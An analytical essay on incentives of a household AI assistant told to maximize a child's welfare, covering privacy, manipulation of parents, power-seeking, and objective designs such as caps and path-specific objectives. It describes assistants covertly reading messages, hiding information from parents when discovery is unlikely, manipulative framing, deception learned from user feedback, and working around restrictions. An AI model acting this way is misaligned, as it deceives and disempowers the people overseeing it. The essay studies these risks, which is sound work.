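Adding a penalty for loss of privacy to the objective restrains the assistant. If the objective deducts 1.5 points for opening the messages, the assistant leaves them closed when the probability of bullying is 10%. It reads them only when the probability is between 15% and 25%, and above that it contacts the school without reading them. But someone has to choose the size of the penalty. If the designers leave the assistant to estimate how much the loss of privacy harms the child, that harm will be as hard to measure as closeness.

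### Good's theorem and what it assumes

The result for the messages is an instance of a general theorem. The statistician I. J. Good showed in 1967 that free information never lowers the expected score of an ideal decision-maker. In the notation used for the assistant, with *X* as the thing observed,

max over *a* of E[W | *a*] ≤ E[ max over *a* of E[W | *a*, *X*] ].

The left side is the best the assistant can expect if it acts without looking, and the right side is what it can expect if it looks first and then chooses the best action given what it finds. The right side can't be smaller, because the assistant can still take the action it would have taken without looking. It is strictly larger whenever some possible finding would make a different action strictly better.

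The theorem assumes that looking takes no money, time or effort and does not alter the situation or remove any options. It also assumes that the decision-maker draws the correct conclusions from what it sees and acts on them, and that nobody else changes their behavior because it looked. Everitt, Fox and colleagues warn that more information can lower an agent's expected utility when other agents adapt. For example, an adversary may become more careful on learning how much the agent knows.

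Current AI models don't reliably notice when reading something will hurt their chances of success. Zhang (2026), in *Seen Is Set in Stone*, gave five models short puzzles about a traveler who can go back in time once but cannot change anything already seen in a record. In one, a dance troupe needs a golden dragon head on its van. An agent that looks at a photo showing the head left behind can no longer go back and load it, so looking first cuts the chance of success from 100% to 30%. In the puzzles with such a trap, Claude Sonnet 5.5 read the harmful record in 56% of attempts and succeeded in 67%, compared with 91% for the best possible policy. DeepSeek Flash read it in only 4%. Sonnet's later moves showed that it understood the rule but hadn't applied it before reading. Attaching a general reminder to every record cut its trap reads to 1%. These puzzles are very different from monitoring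 a family's text messages, but reading those messages can also lose the assistant something it needs, such as the child's willingness to talk.

### What children volunteer

For years, researchers found that teenagers whose parents monitored them got into less trouble. In 2000 the psychologists Håkan Stattin and Margaret Kerr pointed out that the questionnaires had measured what parents knew about their children's activities, not what the parents did to find out. *Parenting and Adolescent Problem Behavior* (Soenens, Vansteenkiste and colleagues, 2006) recounts their argument that this knowledge could have come from what the teenagers chose to tell their parents.

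Stattin and Kerr's data supported this suspicion. They compared teenagers' disclosure with parents' questions and rules. According to Kiesner (2009), only disclosure was reliably related to norm-breaking when the analysis considered all three together, along with how much the teenagers hung out. Later research has mostly agreed about where parents' knowledge comes from. Kapetanovic (2018) cites several studies from 2010 and 2011 and concludes that voluntary disclosure seems to be the most important source, ahead of asking teenagers or their friends and setting rules.

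Soenens and colleagues call it premature to conclude that parents' behavior is unimportant, because how much a teenager discloses may depend on the parents. Misbehavior could also be a cause of low disclosure rather than a result, since a teenager who has been shoplifting has more to hide. And these studies concern teenagers and parents who ask questions, not a nine-year-old and software that reads every message. An assistant with full access might well learn things that no parent could learn by asking.

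The research does undermine the score of 0 for leaving the messages unread. Suppose an unmonitored child would tell a parent about the bullying 60% of the time, and the parent would then contact the school. The family already expects 0.1 × 0.6 × 10 = 0.6 points without the assistant's help, so even messages that always revealed the bullying would add at most 0.4. If the child finds out about the reading, moves the conversations to a friend's phone and confides only 20% of the time, the expected score drops to 0.2. The assistant still gains by reading if it estimates the chance of discovery at less than one half. It also gains by lowering that chance, so an objective that includes the child's reaction gives the assistant a reason to read in secret. This calculation still leaves out anything else the child would have confided over the next ten years.

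The families Wen and colleagues interviewed wanted to keep talking to each other directly even with AI agents in the house. Earlier work that the researchers review found that parental-control tools can lead children to resist and evade them, that children hide things from parents for fear of judgment, and that excessive monitoring can strain the relationship. In the researchers' design, each agent has a separate memory, asks for consent in conversation, and shares data selectively, so what a teenager tells the family therapist agent about cyberbullying doesn't have to reach the agent that handles the groceries.

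A maximizer would have little reason to keep those walls between agents, because any fact that the therapist agent has and the household manager lacks could improve some decision about the child. Without the walls, though, the teenager might stop telling the therapist agent anything. The 13 families were describing products that did not exist, so the study can't show whether such walls would keep children talking.

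### Scotland's Named Person scheme

Scotland legislated for a human role with a similar mandate. The *Children and Young People (Scotland) Act 2014* provided for every child to have a "named person", a trained professional other than the child's parent, who would promote, support or safeguard the child's wellbeing. Health boards were to provide one for each child not yet at school, and local authorities for most schoolchildren. The named person could advise the child or the parents, help them obtain a service, or raise a matter about the child with another public body.

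None of this required a sign of danger, because the policy was to help families earlier instead of waiting until someone had identified a risk. That aim is reasonable, since a threshold of serious harm will always come too late for some children whom an earlier conversation could have helped.

Early help depends on early information, so the Act required public bodies to share it. A body had to pass on information about a child if it thought the information was likely to be relevant to the named person's work and ought to be provided, and if it saw no risk to a criminal investigation. This applied even to confidential information. To decide that information ought to be provided, officials had to conclude that the likely benefit to the child's wellbeing outweighed any likely harm to it.

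That last test is a legal version of the bullying calculation. Under it, privacy matters only to the extent that losing it makes the child worse off. The officials had to consider the child's views where practicable, but the provision did not mention the parents' views, though the file might also contain details of their private lives.

Four charities and three parents challenged the scheme. They lost twice in the Scottish courts, but the UK Supreme Court ruled unanimously in their favor in *The Christian Institute and others v The Lord Advocate* (2016). The court still rejected their broadest argument, that appointing a named person without the parents' consent violated Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects private and family life. The judges found the scheme's aims legitimate and its general design reasonable, since requiring consent would leave less scope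 for early intervention. McCorkindale and McCarthy emphasize in *Named persons in the supreme court* that the ruling "unambiguously dismisses" the claim that the scheme in itself unjustifiably interfered with family life.

The information-sharing rules failed. Under existing data protection law, a public body could disclose information about a child without consent if this was necessary to protect the child's "vital interests" or to carry out a statutory function. The 2014 Act required only that disclosure be likely to benefit wellbeing or likely to be relevant to a function. To work out which standard applied, officials had to read the Act against data protection law, which made exceptions for disclosures that legislation required. The Supreme Court called the result "a logical puzzle". The rules were too hard to follow to satisfy Article 8's requirement that an interference be in accordance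 with the law.

The missing safeguards worried the judges even more. Officials could pass details of a teenager's contraception, pregnancy or sexually transmitted disease to a wide range of authorities without telling the teenager or the parents, even when there was no compelling reason for secrecy. The criteria set too low a threshold for overriding confidentiality, so some disclosures would probably be disproportionate. The judges also saw a risk that parents would think they had to accept the named person's advice, and that officials would treat a refusal as evidence of a risk of harm. Local Government Lawyer's *The 'Named Persons' Scheme* quotes them as writing that the state must, up to a point, let families raise children "in their own way".

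The government tried to repair the scheme with a new bill and a code of practice on sharing information, but in September 2019 Deputy First Minister John Swinney told the Scottish Parliament that the mandatory scheme "will now not happen" (Holyrood, *John Swinney officially scraps 'named person' plan*). Voluntary points of contact continued where councils and health boards wanted to offer them and parents wanted to use them (Scottish Legal News, *Scottish government admits defeat over Named Person scheme*). The information-sharing duties never came into force, and the *Children (Care and Justice) (Scotland) Act 2024* repealed them on 5 May 2025.

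The judges accepted giving every child a professional responsible for their wellbeing, but rejected the rules that would have kept that professional informed. Relevance to wellbeing is a weak test because almost everything in a family meets it. The judges asked for clear guidance on when a disclosure is proportionate, and they objected to keeping families uninformed without good reason. These problems could be fixed without a harm threshold, and a serious-harm trigger would itself need some monitoring to detect harm. A household assistant could follow similar rules by telling the family which messages it has opened and why.

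The comparison has limits. A named person would have received scattered reports from schools and clinics, while an assistant may already have the family's entire message history. Parents also install the assistant themselves, although their consent does not settle what the child would want kept private. Article 8 mainly constrains public authorities, but data protection law also applies to companies.

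### AI agents that read more than a task needs

Many privacy laws include the principle of data minimization, which *Privacy Preference Controls for Agentic Systems* (2026) defines as collecting, using or sharing only necessary personal information. Several 2026 evaluations test whether AI agents follow it. They check what an agent opens as well as what it says, because an agent can read a private file without mentioning it.

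*PrivacyPeek* (Zhang, Han et al., 2026) tested ten agents on 1,182 ordinary tasks with no attacker involved. The researchers decided in advance which data each task required. All ten agents opened sensitive data outside that scope, from 7% of cases for the most restrained agent to 52% for the least restrained, Claude Sonnet 4. In one type of case, an agent retrieved itemized purchases that it didn't need and that revealed a pregnancy. Agents that completed more tasks tended to take more data, but GPT-5.1 completed nearly as many as Claude Sonnet 4 and overreached in only 21% of cases. These models are old by the standards of late 2026.

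An agent may open a private source even when it has an equally good alternative. *PrivacySkills* (Biéchy, Eichler and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on tasks where they could ask the user for a missing fact, look it up publicly or open a confidential account. To find an arrival terminal, for example, an agent could check a flight-tracking page or open a travel account that also contained passport details. Five open-weight models opened the confidential source in 30% of successful runs on average, and in 45% when the user was unavailable, as parents often are when they are at work or asleep. An instruction to protect privacy lowered the 30% rate by only about one percentage point, but combining the instruction with labels that rated each source's intrusiveness roughly halved the rate.

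Newer models can do much better. *Accessed, never disclosed* (Lee, Banerjee and Lee, 2026) gave five models clinical questions that required no patient identifiers, and a tool that could fetch them. Claude Opus 4.8 never used the tool on these questions. GPT-5.5 stopped using it once the instructions were strict enough, but the other three sometimes fetched identifiers even under the strictest policy. In about half to nine-tenths of those cases, depending on the model, the identifiers did not appear in the answer, so someone reading only the answers would have missed the access. All three were far more likely to fetch identifiers when a user claimed, without support, that someone had approved the workflow. Overall, the extra data did not clearly make the answers more complete.

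These results therefore don't show agents following the value-of-information calculation. An agent that fetches an identifier it has no use for is being careless, and better training can evidently fix much of that. A welfare maximizer, by contrast, reads the family's data because it estimates that the data would help.

The evaluations also depend on the task having clear limits. *AgentPrivArena* (2026) tests whether each fact was necessary to complete the task. *PrivacyPeek* counts an item as within scope only if the agent could not complete the task correctly without it. For booking a dentist appointment, that covers the calendar and the dentist's number. But if the task is to do whatever is best for the child, completing it correctly means reaching the highest expected welfare, and leaving out almost any source could lower that. Nearly all the family's data is then within scope, so data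 minimization forbids almost nothing.

Lee and colleagues found that a check before each tool use nearly eliminated the hidden access in the one model they tested it on. The check worked because they had specified what counted as necessary for each kind of task. For a welfare maximizer, the criterion would have to be whether reading the child's messages might improve a decision about the child, so the check would nearly always allow it.

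## Persuading parents and taking over their decisions

Reading the family's data helps the child only if somebody acts on it, and in most households that person is a parent. Parents sign forms, fill prescriptions and plan the family's weekends. An assistant that has worked out which option is best for the child can try to persuade the parents to choose it, or it can make the choice itself.

### The test for a control incentive

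An agent has an instrumental control incentive on something if influencing it is a means to a higher score. Everitt and colleagues make this precise by asking whether it would matter to the agent if it could choose its effect on a variable *X* separately from its effects on everything else. Given what the agent observes, pa, the incentive exists if, under every optimal policy, some decision *d* gives

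E[U_{X_d} | pa] ≠ E[U | pa].

U is the agent's utility. U_{X_d} is the utility that results when *X* takes the value it would have had under *d*, while everything else follows from the agent's actual decision.

In the swimming lessons example, the child's expected welfare is 74 with the lessons and 71 with the visit to the grandparent. Suppose the parents have a 20% chance of keeping the lessons if the assistant stays silent and a 40% chance if it argues for them. With the message, expected welfare is 71 + 0.4 × 3 = 72.2. If the assistant sent the message but the parents believed what they would have believed without it, expected welfare would be 71 + 0.2 × 3 = 71.6. Expected welfare is higher when the message changes the parents' beliefs, so the assistant has an incentive to influence those beliefs.

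The graphical test needs no numbers. Everitt and colleagues prove that a diagram with one decision allows this incentive on *X* if and only if a directed path runs from the decision through *X* to the utility. In the household diagram, the path *D* → *B* → *H* → *W* goes through both the parents' beliefs and the household's choices, so the diagram allows the incentive on both. *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour* (Carey, Langlois and colleagues, 2020), which presents an earlier version of the theory, gives the example of a lecturer deciding whether to put a lecture online. The lecturer has a control incentive on attendance, which affects test results, but not on student illness, which also affects them, because the lecturer can't change it.

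The test does not detect side effects. Suppose a year of corrections leaves a mother less sure of her own judgment, and her confidence does not affect the child. Then no path runs from her confidence to *W*, so the assistant has no incentive either to lower her confidence or to protect it.

Everitt and colleagues warn that the graph can't compare the strength of different incentives. It is the same whether parents usually ignore the assistant's advice or nearly always follow it. They also warn that the graph requires someone to know the causal relationships, which in a family keep changing. Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023) add in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* that an agent may not act on an incentive it has, and that influencing people will more often be worthwhile for a system that can do it with little effort. Persuasion was already becoming easier when they wrote. They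 cite a study in which language models wrote political messages as persuasive as those written by people.

### From advice to delegated authority

An assistant can influence the decision about swimming in several ways. The probabilities below are illustrative.

| Step | What the assistant does | Chance the lessons continue | Expected *W* | What the parents lose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Silence | Nothing | 20% | 71.6 | Nothing |
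| Advice | Recommends the lessons and also gives the case for the visit | 40% | 72.2 | A few minutes |
| Selective framing | Mentions only recent child drownings | 60% | 72.8 | A balanced view of the choice |
| Default | Renews the lessons unless the parents cancel | 80% | 73.4 | The need for their agreement |
| Gatekeeping | Leaves the grandparent's messages out of the daily digest | 90% | 73.7 | Facts they needed to decide |
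| Delegated authority | Chooses all the child's activities under a general permission | 100% | 74.0 | The decision |

Advice can make parents more capable. *PACEE* (Mei, Fu and colleagues, 2025) describes an assistant that helps parents talk with children aged three to six about emotions. It suggests things to say and gives the parent feedback afterward, but never coaches the child directly. All five parents interviewed beforehand wanted to keep the primary role, and one said the AI should speak less when parents take the lead and step in when they struggle. In a trial with 16 parent-child pairs, the children were more engaged than when parents used an ordinary chatbot, and the parents became more confident. The assistant also keeps the parent's report about the child separate from its own analysis, so the parent can compare the two and more easily question the assistant's influence.

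Selective framing can mislead even when every statement is true. Carroll and colleagues give the example of someone who wants to keep another person off a plane and tells them about real, recent crashes. Parents who check the assistant's drowning reports will find them accurate and still come away with the wrong idea of the risk.

A default works even when nobody reads the message. Carroll and colleagues mention organ donation, where registration rises sharply if people have to opt out instead of opting in, because changing a default takes effort. Busy parents are especially susceptible to defaults. Gatekeeping goes further by removing an option from view. A search engine that people rely on can do this by hiding results to suit its own objective, a power Carroll and colleagues describe as coercive. Family planner apps already condense email into a digest, which means leaving some things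 out.

General permission to decide is the most useful kind for the assistant, because with it the assistant no longer has to persuade the parents each time. Parents may grant it gladly, and delegating a tedious decision can be sensible. But an assistant told to maximize the child's welfare has a reason to ask early for the broadest permission it can get.

As with reading the child's messages, the risk of discovery might deter the assistant from hiding messages. Suppose the parents would uninstall it if they found out, and it values its future help at 10 points. If the chance of discovery is 5%, hiding the messages carries an expected loss of 0.5 points and gains only 0.3 over the default, so the assistant chooses the default. If the chance is 2%, the expected loss falls to 0.2 points and the assistant hides them.

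### One person's preference as the household rule

Families already have some experience with defaults that one member sets for everyone. In *You Can't Just Automate It*, Hong, Chen and colleagues (2026) toured the homes of 21 Taiwanese families and individually interviewed 23 parents and 23 children aged 7 to 12 about how they used energy at home. They then had each family design a future device together.

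In one family, an engineer capped the water heater at 42°C because he thought it was wasteful to heat water too much and then cool it. His wife found the showers cold and raised the limit to 50°C in winter, but he kept turning it back. She eventually gave in and got used to adjusting the temperature herself before each shower. In another home, the father sometimes disabled a wall control so that his wife couldn't use the voice assistant to turn on the lights in the morning. She thought it was broken. A third woman had to use her husband's phone to change the air-conditioning schedule.

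None of these husbands had to persuade anyone. The man who disabled the wall control said of his ideal smart home, "The best way is no communication." Hong and colleagues conclude that once a personal preference is in the settings, it can look like a household decision and last like one. The same could happen with the estimates of an assistant that maximizes a child's welfare.

Delegation can also be hard to reverse. When that family's network failed, its automated devices stopped working together, and the father observed that people can forget what they are supposed to do by hand. Similarly, parents who haven't chosen an after-school activity for three years may no longer know which ones their child enjoys.

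People set up all of this automation, so the study doesn't show what an AI agent would do. Its 21 families are also too few to show how common such conflicts are. Some family members resisted. One girl woke and cried within minutes whenever the air conditioner shut off on schedule, so her mother adjusted it around her sleep. Another girl took charge of the air conditioning and scolded her mother for leaving it on.

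Hong and colleagues suggest that a setting could show whose comfort it serves, who changed it, and why, and that defaults could lapse unless the family reaffirms them. In the swimming example, the assistant would have to show the family that it had renewed the lessons and ask again each term. An assistant that maximizes the child's welfare would not choose this design, because a default is more likely to stay in place if nobody notices it.

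### Persuasion, coercion and manipulation

Carroll and colleagues (2023) suggest that a definition of manipulation might include the system's incentives, its intent, whether its influence is covert, and whether that influence does harm. They distinguish manipulation from persuasion and coercion mainly by covertness, since a manipulated person doesn't know about the attempt to influence them. Someone who knows about the attempt and meaningfully assents to it has been persuaded, while someone who knows but doesn't assent has been coerced.

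By this standard, balanced advice about the lessons is persuasion, openly locking a tablet against a parent's wishes is coercion, and hiding the grandparent's messages is manipulation. Selective framing is harder to classify, because the parents know the assistant is recommending something but not that it chose the facts for their effect. Carroll and colleagues admit that it is unclear how much a person has to be unaware of for influence to count as manipulation. Parents might, for example, know they are talking to an AI but not that it is trying to maximize *W*.

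Some researchers have proposed counting all intentional influence as manipulation, whether or not it does harm. Carroll and colleagues object that a program that chooses the order of math exercises is supposed to change what students believe, and would be useless if it didn't. The same is true of an assistant that tells parents about a nut allergy.

Carroll and colleagues say that a system intends an effect if one can understand the system as planning for how that effect serves its objective, which doesn't require anything like a human mind. A designer could test for intent by changing how simulated parents respond. If the parents stop reacting to reports of drowning and the assistant switches to warnings about obesity, always making the same recommendation, the pattern is unlikely to be an accident.

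Harm is the most misleading of the four in a family, because the assistant's influence might benefit the child. Carroll and colleagues note that people may consider some paternalistic nudges beneficial, while others object that even these can bypass a person's deliberation. If a trick gets the parents to keep the lessons, the child gains three points, and *W* doesn't include what the parents lose.

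The parents' later approval doesn't show that the assistant was right to persuade them. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) describes a woman who asks her assistant to refuse all her future requests for unhealthy food, and later asks it to ignore that instruction and order fast food. An assistant that maximizes her future satisfaction might soothe her worries about her health, because that would make her easier to please. She would end up content with a change that her earlier self would have found horrifying.

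The paper models such cases by letting the reward function depend on the person's mental state, which the AI can alter. It compares eight objectives and finds that each either risks undesirable influence or is too cautious. If designers had the parents rate the assistant at the end of the year, it would gain by changing them into people who approve of it. If designers used only the parents' original preferences, the assistant might hold them to a screen-time rule that they had good reason to abandon. A stricter objective allows a policy only if the person would rate it at least as highly as doing nothing in every mental state they could reach, and often no policy except doing nothing meets that condition.

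Time matters too. For a simple class of cases, the 2024 paper proves that if changing someone's preferences leads to higher average reward afterward, an agent that counts each moment's reward by the preferences the person has at that moment will make the change if it plans far enough ahead. A welfare maximizer faces a similar calculation with the parents. Suppose a campaign to change their whole attitude to screens costs the child 2 points in family tension and gains 0.1 points a month afterward. It breaks even after 20 months. An assistant that plans for one school year leaves the subject alone, while one that plans until the nine-year-old turns 18 starts the campaign. (A short horizon has its own risks, because the assistant then ignores trust it will lose later.)

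### Models that learned whom to manipulate

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested whether training can produce manipulation that nobody asked for. They repeatedly trained a small language model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, on approval from simulated users. The model acted as a therapist, booked travel, advised people who were considering something harmful, and answered political questions. Llama-3-8B-Instruct also played the users and gave their ratings, except in the advice setting, where GPT-4o-mini did the rating. The model had already had safety training, and at first it almost always behaved well outside the advice setting.

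Harmful behavior appeared within a few rounds. When a booking tool failed, for instance, users could not see the error and tended to give bad ratings if the model reported it. The model learned to report that the booking had succeeded, or to raise doubts about taking the trip.

In the therapy setting, the researchers then made only 2% of users willing to reward harmful encouragement. Those users' descriptions implied that they were gullible or depended too much on the chatbot. The model learned to encourage harmful behavior, such as drug use, in those users while giving everyone else appropriate advice. It still learned to target these users when the descriptions did not say they were gullible.

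The model also wrote out its reasoning in a version of the therapy setting where 10% of users were exploitable. It almost always justified harmful replies by appealing to the user's well-being, and was quite often willing to deceive users for what it called their own good. Williams and colleagues caution that such written reasoning may not reflect how a model reaches its answers. Still, an assistant's claim that it acted for the child's sake would be poor evidence that it did.

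The remedies tested worked only partly. Mixing in safety data did little, even when it made up 75% of the training data. Having another model filter out harmful conversations helped more, but in the booking setting the trained model stopped lying and instead steered users away from booking, which is harder to detect. Standard tests for flattery and toxic language often showed no change in the manipulative models.

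These models are small and old by late 2026 standards, and no real people took part. Conversations lasted only one or two exchanges because training became unstable in longer ones. The models also maximized approval rather than anyone's welfare. But if a company trained a household assistant on parents' ratings, the assistant could raise its score by sending messages that changed what the parents thought, as in these experiments. For an assistant that maximized *W*, approval would help only when it needed a parent to agree to something. In a two-parent family, it would then have a reason to find out which parent gives in more easily when tired, and to ask that parent.

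### Helping one person at another's expense

An assistant can leave parents with less control even without deceiving anyone. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (Yang, Cakmak and colleagues, 2025) studies this effect in a simulated five-by-five grid with a user, a bystander and an assistant trained to help only the user. The user and bystander move toward goals, while the assistant moves boxes that can block their way.

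The researchers measured each person's control as empowerment, the mutual information between that person's next three actions and the state of the grid afterward. Empowerment is high when different actions lead to different outcomes and zero when the person's actions don't affect the outcome. They counted a bystander as disempowered if the trained assistant left the bystander with less empowerment than an assistant acting at random did.

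The tests used 100 random layouts for each set of abilities. One assistant maximized the user's empowerment, and another inferred the user's goal and pursued it.

| What the assistant can do | Bystander disempowered when the assistant maximizes the user's empowerment | Bystander disempowered when the assistant pursues the user's inferred goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push nearby boxes | 43% | 49% |
| Push or pull nearby boxes | 56% | 61% |
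| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander for three steps | 27% | 96% |

More ability didn't always make things worse for the bystander. The objective mattered most once the assistant could freeze people. Yang and colleagues suspect that the goal-pursuing assistant treats the bystander's movements as noise that gets in the user's way. The other assistant plans for a bystander who moves at random, so it has less reason to stop those movements. Sometimes the assistant caused harm by not helping. In one layout, the bystander began trapped in a corner, and the assistant left the box in place because the user's goal never appeared there.

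If the child is the user and the parents are bystanders, a welfare maximizer more closely resembles the goal-pursuing assistant, because it has a definite aim that a parent's change of plan can interfere with. The comparison is only rough, since the simulated bystanders follow fixed rules, while parents can complain, change the password or uninstall the assistant.

Yang and colleagues also trained an assistant to maximize the sum of the user's and the bystander's empowerment. In 106 layouts where the original assistant had disempowered the bystander, the new objective increased the bystander's empowerment in 52% and made no significant difference in the rest. The user reached fewer goals as a result. The researchers gave both people equal weight but say there is no correct answer about whom to prioritize. A designer who added the parents' control to *W* would also have to choose how much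 weight to give it, and accept somewhat lower expected welfare for the child.

### Would an assistant seek power over the family?

*Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2019), by Alexander Turner and colleagues, gives mathematical form to the more general argument that agents with very different goals would all want power. The paper measures the power of a situation roughly by how well an optimal agent could do from there, averaged over many possible goals. It proves that in environments with certain symmetries, the best policy for most goals is to move toward situations that keep more options open. Access to the bank card and the school account, as well as the calendar, would be useful to a household assistant whether it later wanted to change the child's diet, bedtime or school.

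The theorem doesn't imply that the more powerful option is always better. An appendix to the paper gives a small example in which one move leads to a situation with power 3/4 and another to one with power 2/3, yet the second move is more likely to be optimal. Seeking power can delay more direct help. If the child needs an inhaler today, spending a month gaining control of the family's bank account is of little use to the assistant.

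Philosophers have also questioned how well such results predict what agents will do. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) argues that showing that power would help an agent achieve a goal is much easier than showing that the agent will pursue it, because agents have several goals and aren't always willing to sacrifice the rest for one. The paper is about whether AI would disempower humanity, and it holds that defenders of the instrumental convergence argument must show that agents would accept a catastrophe on that scale to gain power.

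This objection works well for assistants built on language models, which are also trained to be honest and follow instructions, but less well for a strict welfare maximizer, which by definition has only one goal. The sacrifice is also far smaller in a household, so an assistant that would never harm humanity might still overrule a parent about a child's bedtime.

Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, finds some truth in the claim that power is useful for many goals. But he doubts that the claim predicts much, because one often can't tell which option gives an agent more power without knowing the agent's goals. He thinks the claim is more useful for agents that have a good chance of gaining absolute or nearly absolute power. Uncertainty about goals matters less here, because the designers have given the assistant its goal. An assistant that runs the calendar,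 messages, purchases and locks also comes closer to having a chance at near-absolute power, though only within one family.

Current agents sometimes put completing a task ahead of obeying a restriction. In October 2026, Anthropic reported that its Claude models had taken unintended actions on real websites during evaluations and internal use, in most cases by working around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic called the impact minimal. Working around a restriction is different from accumulating power, and these incidents didn't involve parents, but they give designers a reason not to assume that an assistant will treat a parent's refusal as final.

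### Removing the reason to persuade

Designers could let the assistant talk to the parents but give it no incentive to change their minds. Everitt and colleagues suggested something similar for a recommendation system that might stir up users' emotions to get more clicks. Its designers could reward it for the clicks that a separate model predicts from the user's original opinions, rather than for actual clicks.

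*Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (2022), by Sebastian Farquhar, Ryan Carey and Tom Everitt, generalizes the idea. The designers mark part of the world as delicate, meaning that the agent should have no incentive to control it, and choose a baseline action, such as staying silent. The agent then scores each action by how it would affect the objective if the delicate part behaved as it would have under the baseline. For the household assistant, the delicate part is the parents' beliefs, so it has to score each action as if the parents believed what they would have believed had it said nothing.

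This works for the swimming lessons. With the parents' beliefs held at their baseline, the lessons have a 20% chance of continuing whatever the assistant says. Balanced advice, the drowning reports and silence all score 71.6, so the assistant has no reason to prefer the drowning reports.

The same change can stop an assistant from doing its most useful work. In the empty inhaler case, suppose the parents have put off the refill because they don't understand how soon it will matter. These values are again illustrative.

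| Action | Expected *W* | Path-specific score |
|---|---|---|
| Stay silent | 80 | 80 |
| Remind the parents accurately | 86 | 80 |
| Exaggerate the danger to them | 87 | 80 |
| Order the refill without asking | 85 | 85 |

An ordinary maximizer exaggerates the danger because a frightened parent drives to the pharmacy sooner. The path-specific assistant has no reason to exaggerate or to send the reminder, since both work only by changing what the parents believe. But ordering the refill still counts in full, so the assistant orders it and overrides the parents' decision. Removing the incentive to manipulate has made taking over relatively more attractive. If the designers also mark the family's purchases as delicate, ordering scores 80 as well, and the assistant has no reason to do anything about the inhaler.

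A path-specific objective stops rewarding the assistant for changing beliefs but doesn't forbid it to change them. If the assistant orders refills every month, the parents may stop checking the inhaler, and the objective gives the assistant no reason to prevent that.

Carey and colleagues also point out that removing an incentive to influence one variable does little if another variable can stand in for it. Suppose the designers mark the parents' beliefs as delicate but still let the assistant earn points through the family calendar. It could fill every Saturday with the child's activities. The parents would look at the calendar and conclude that they had no time to visit the grandparent, which the assistant would otherwise have had to tell them.

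Judging the assistant against a baseline of how the parents would have changed without it also raises problems. Carroll and colleagues ask in their 2023 paper what it would mean for a recommendation system to be absent, since users might switch to a competitor or to none. After a family has had a household assistant for three years, nobody can say with confidence what the parents would believe without it. According to the 2024 paper, using this baseline also gives up the chance to help people improve beyond how they would have changed on their own. If a father would never have learned to recognize an asthma attack by himself, the assistant gets no credit for teaching him.

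Designers might try to protect only the parents' values and let the assistant earn credit for informing them of facts. That would restore the reminder about the inhaler, but also the drowning reports, which are facts too. They could instead train the assistant's advice on a separate score for accuracy and balance that doesn't depend on what the parents decide. The assistant would then have a reason to mention both the drownings and how rare they are, but someone other than the maximizer would have to judge what counts as balanced.

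## Three ways to build a serious-harm rule into an assistant

A path-specific objective changes which methods of influencing the parents are worth an assistant's while. A serious-harm trigger should limit when it acts against them at all. Designers could turn "act only on serious harm" into at least three different programs:

- A capped objective replaces W with min(W, 40), so the assistant gets no credit for welfare above 40.
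- A harm minimizer picks the action with the lowest probability of serious harm, P(W < 40).
- A permission gate forbids the assistant to override the parents unless the estimated risk of serious harm under their decision passes a set line, here 10%.

The cap and the harm minimizer replace the assistant's goal. The gate restricts only the assistant's actions, so an assistant with a gate can still be a welfare maximizer.

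### A takeover that halves a small risk

Suppose the nine-year-old's life is going well. If the assistant leaves the family alone, W has a 98% chance of being 70 and a 2% chance of falling to 20 because something goes badly wrong. If the assistant takes over and decides, without the parents' consent, what the child eats and where the child goes, these chances become 99% and 1%. Expected welfare rises from 0.98 × 70 + 0.02 × 20 = 69.0 to 0.99 × 70 + 0.01 × 20 = 69.5. The capped score rises from 0.98 × 40 + 0.02 × 20 = 39.6 to 39.8.

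The assistant could instead impose music lessons that the parents don't want. The lessons would leave the 2% risk unchanged and raise W from 70 to 75 if nothing goes wrong.

| | Leave the family alone | Take over | Impose music lessons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected W | 69.0 | 69.5 | 73.9 |
| Capped score | 39.6 | 39.8 | 39.6 |
| Probability of serious harm | 2% | 1% | 2% |
| Gate at 10% | Allowed | Forbidden | Forbidden |

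The welfare maximizer insists on the lessons and, given the chance, takes over. The capped agent and the harm minimizer are indifferent to the lessons, but they also take over. Only the gate prevents the takeover, because a 2% risk is below its threshold.

A cap therefore stops the assistant from pushing for ordinary improvements such as whole-grain pasta and earlier bedtimes, but the assistant would still try to remove the small risks that every childhood contains.

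### How a cap can make the assistant more intrusive

Ignoring welfare above 40 also removes a reason not to take over. Suppose a takeover makes the whole family unhappy, so that when nothing goes wrong, W is 60 instead of 70. Expected welfare under the takeover is then 59.6, and the welfare maximizer does not take over. The capped score is still 39.8, so the capped agent and the harm minimizer both do.

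Both would go further if they could. Keeping the child indoors all day might hold W at 41 with no risk of serious harm. If the assistant's score is capped at 40, that plan earns the maximum, so Thomas Murray's barricaded yard may be the best plan.

A small change in risk can also end the capped agent's indifference to music lessons. If the walk to the teacher's house raises the risk of serious harm from 2% to 2.01%, the capped score falls by 0.002, and the child's enjoyment doesn't offset this. The agent then has a reason to stop lessons that both parents want and that make the child almost five points better off. Designers could raise the cap to 70 to protect the child's ordinary happiness, but the agent would then push for improvement again whenever the child was below 70.

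The capped agent and the harm minimizer part ways when a child is already in serious trouble. The capped agent also considers how far W falls below 40, because

40 − E[min(W, 40)] = E[max(0, 40 − W)].

The right side is the expected shortfall, which is 0.02 × 20 = 0.4 points if the assistant leaves the family alone. The harm minimizer counts only whether W is below 40. Suppose an illness has left the child with a W of 35, which is certain to stay there without treatment, and the only treatment is equally likely to raise W to 41 or to kill the child, which counts as 0. The harm minimizer chooses the treatment because it cuts the probability of serious harm from 100% to 50%. The cap is the better goal because the capped agent declines the treatment, which scores 20, while doing nothing scores 35.

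A cap also limits how much the assistant can gain. With the child at 39.6 out of a possible 40, all the monitoring, persuasion and control in the world can add only 0.4 points, so even a modest cost on each override would outweigh it. Without such a cost, however, the assistant pursues the 0.4 points as far as it can. (This is what separates it from a satisficer, which accepts any option that is good enough.)

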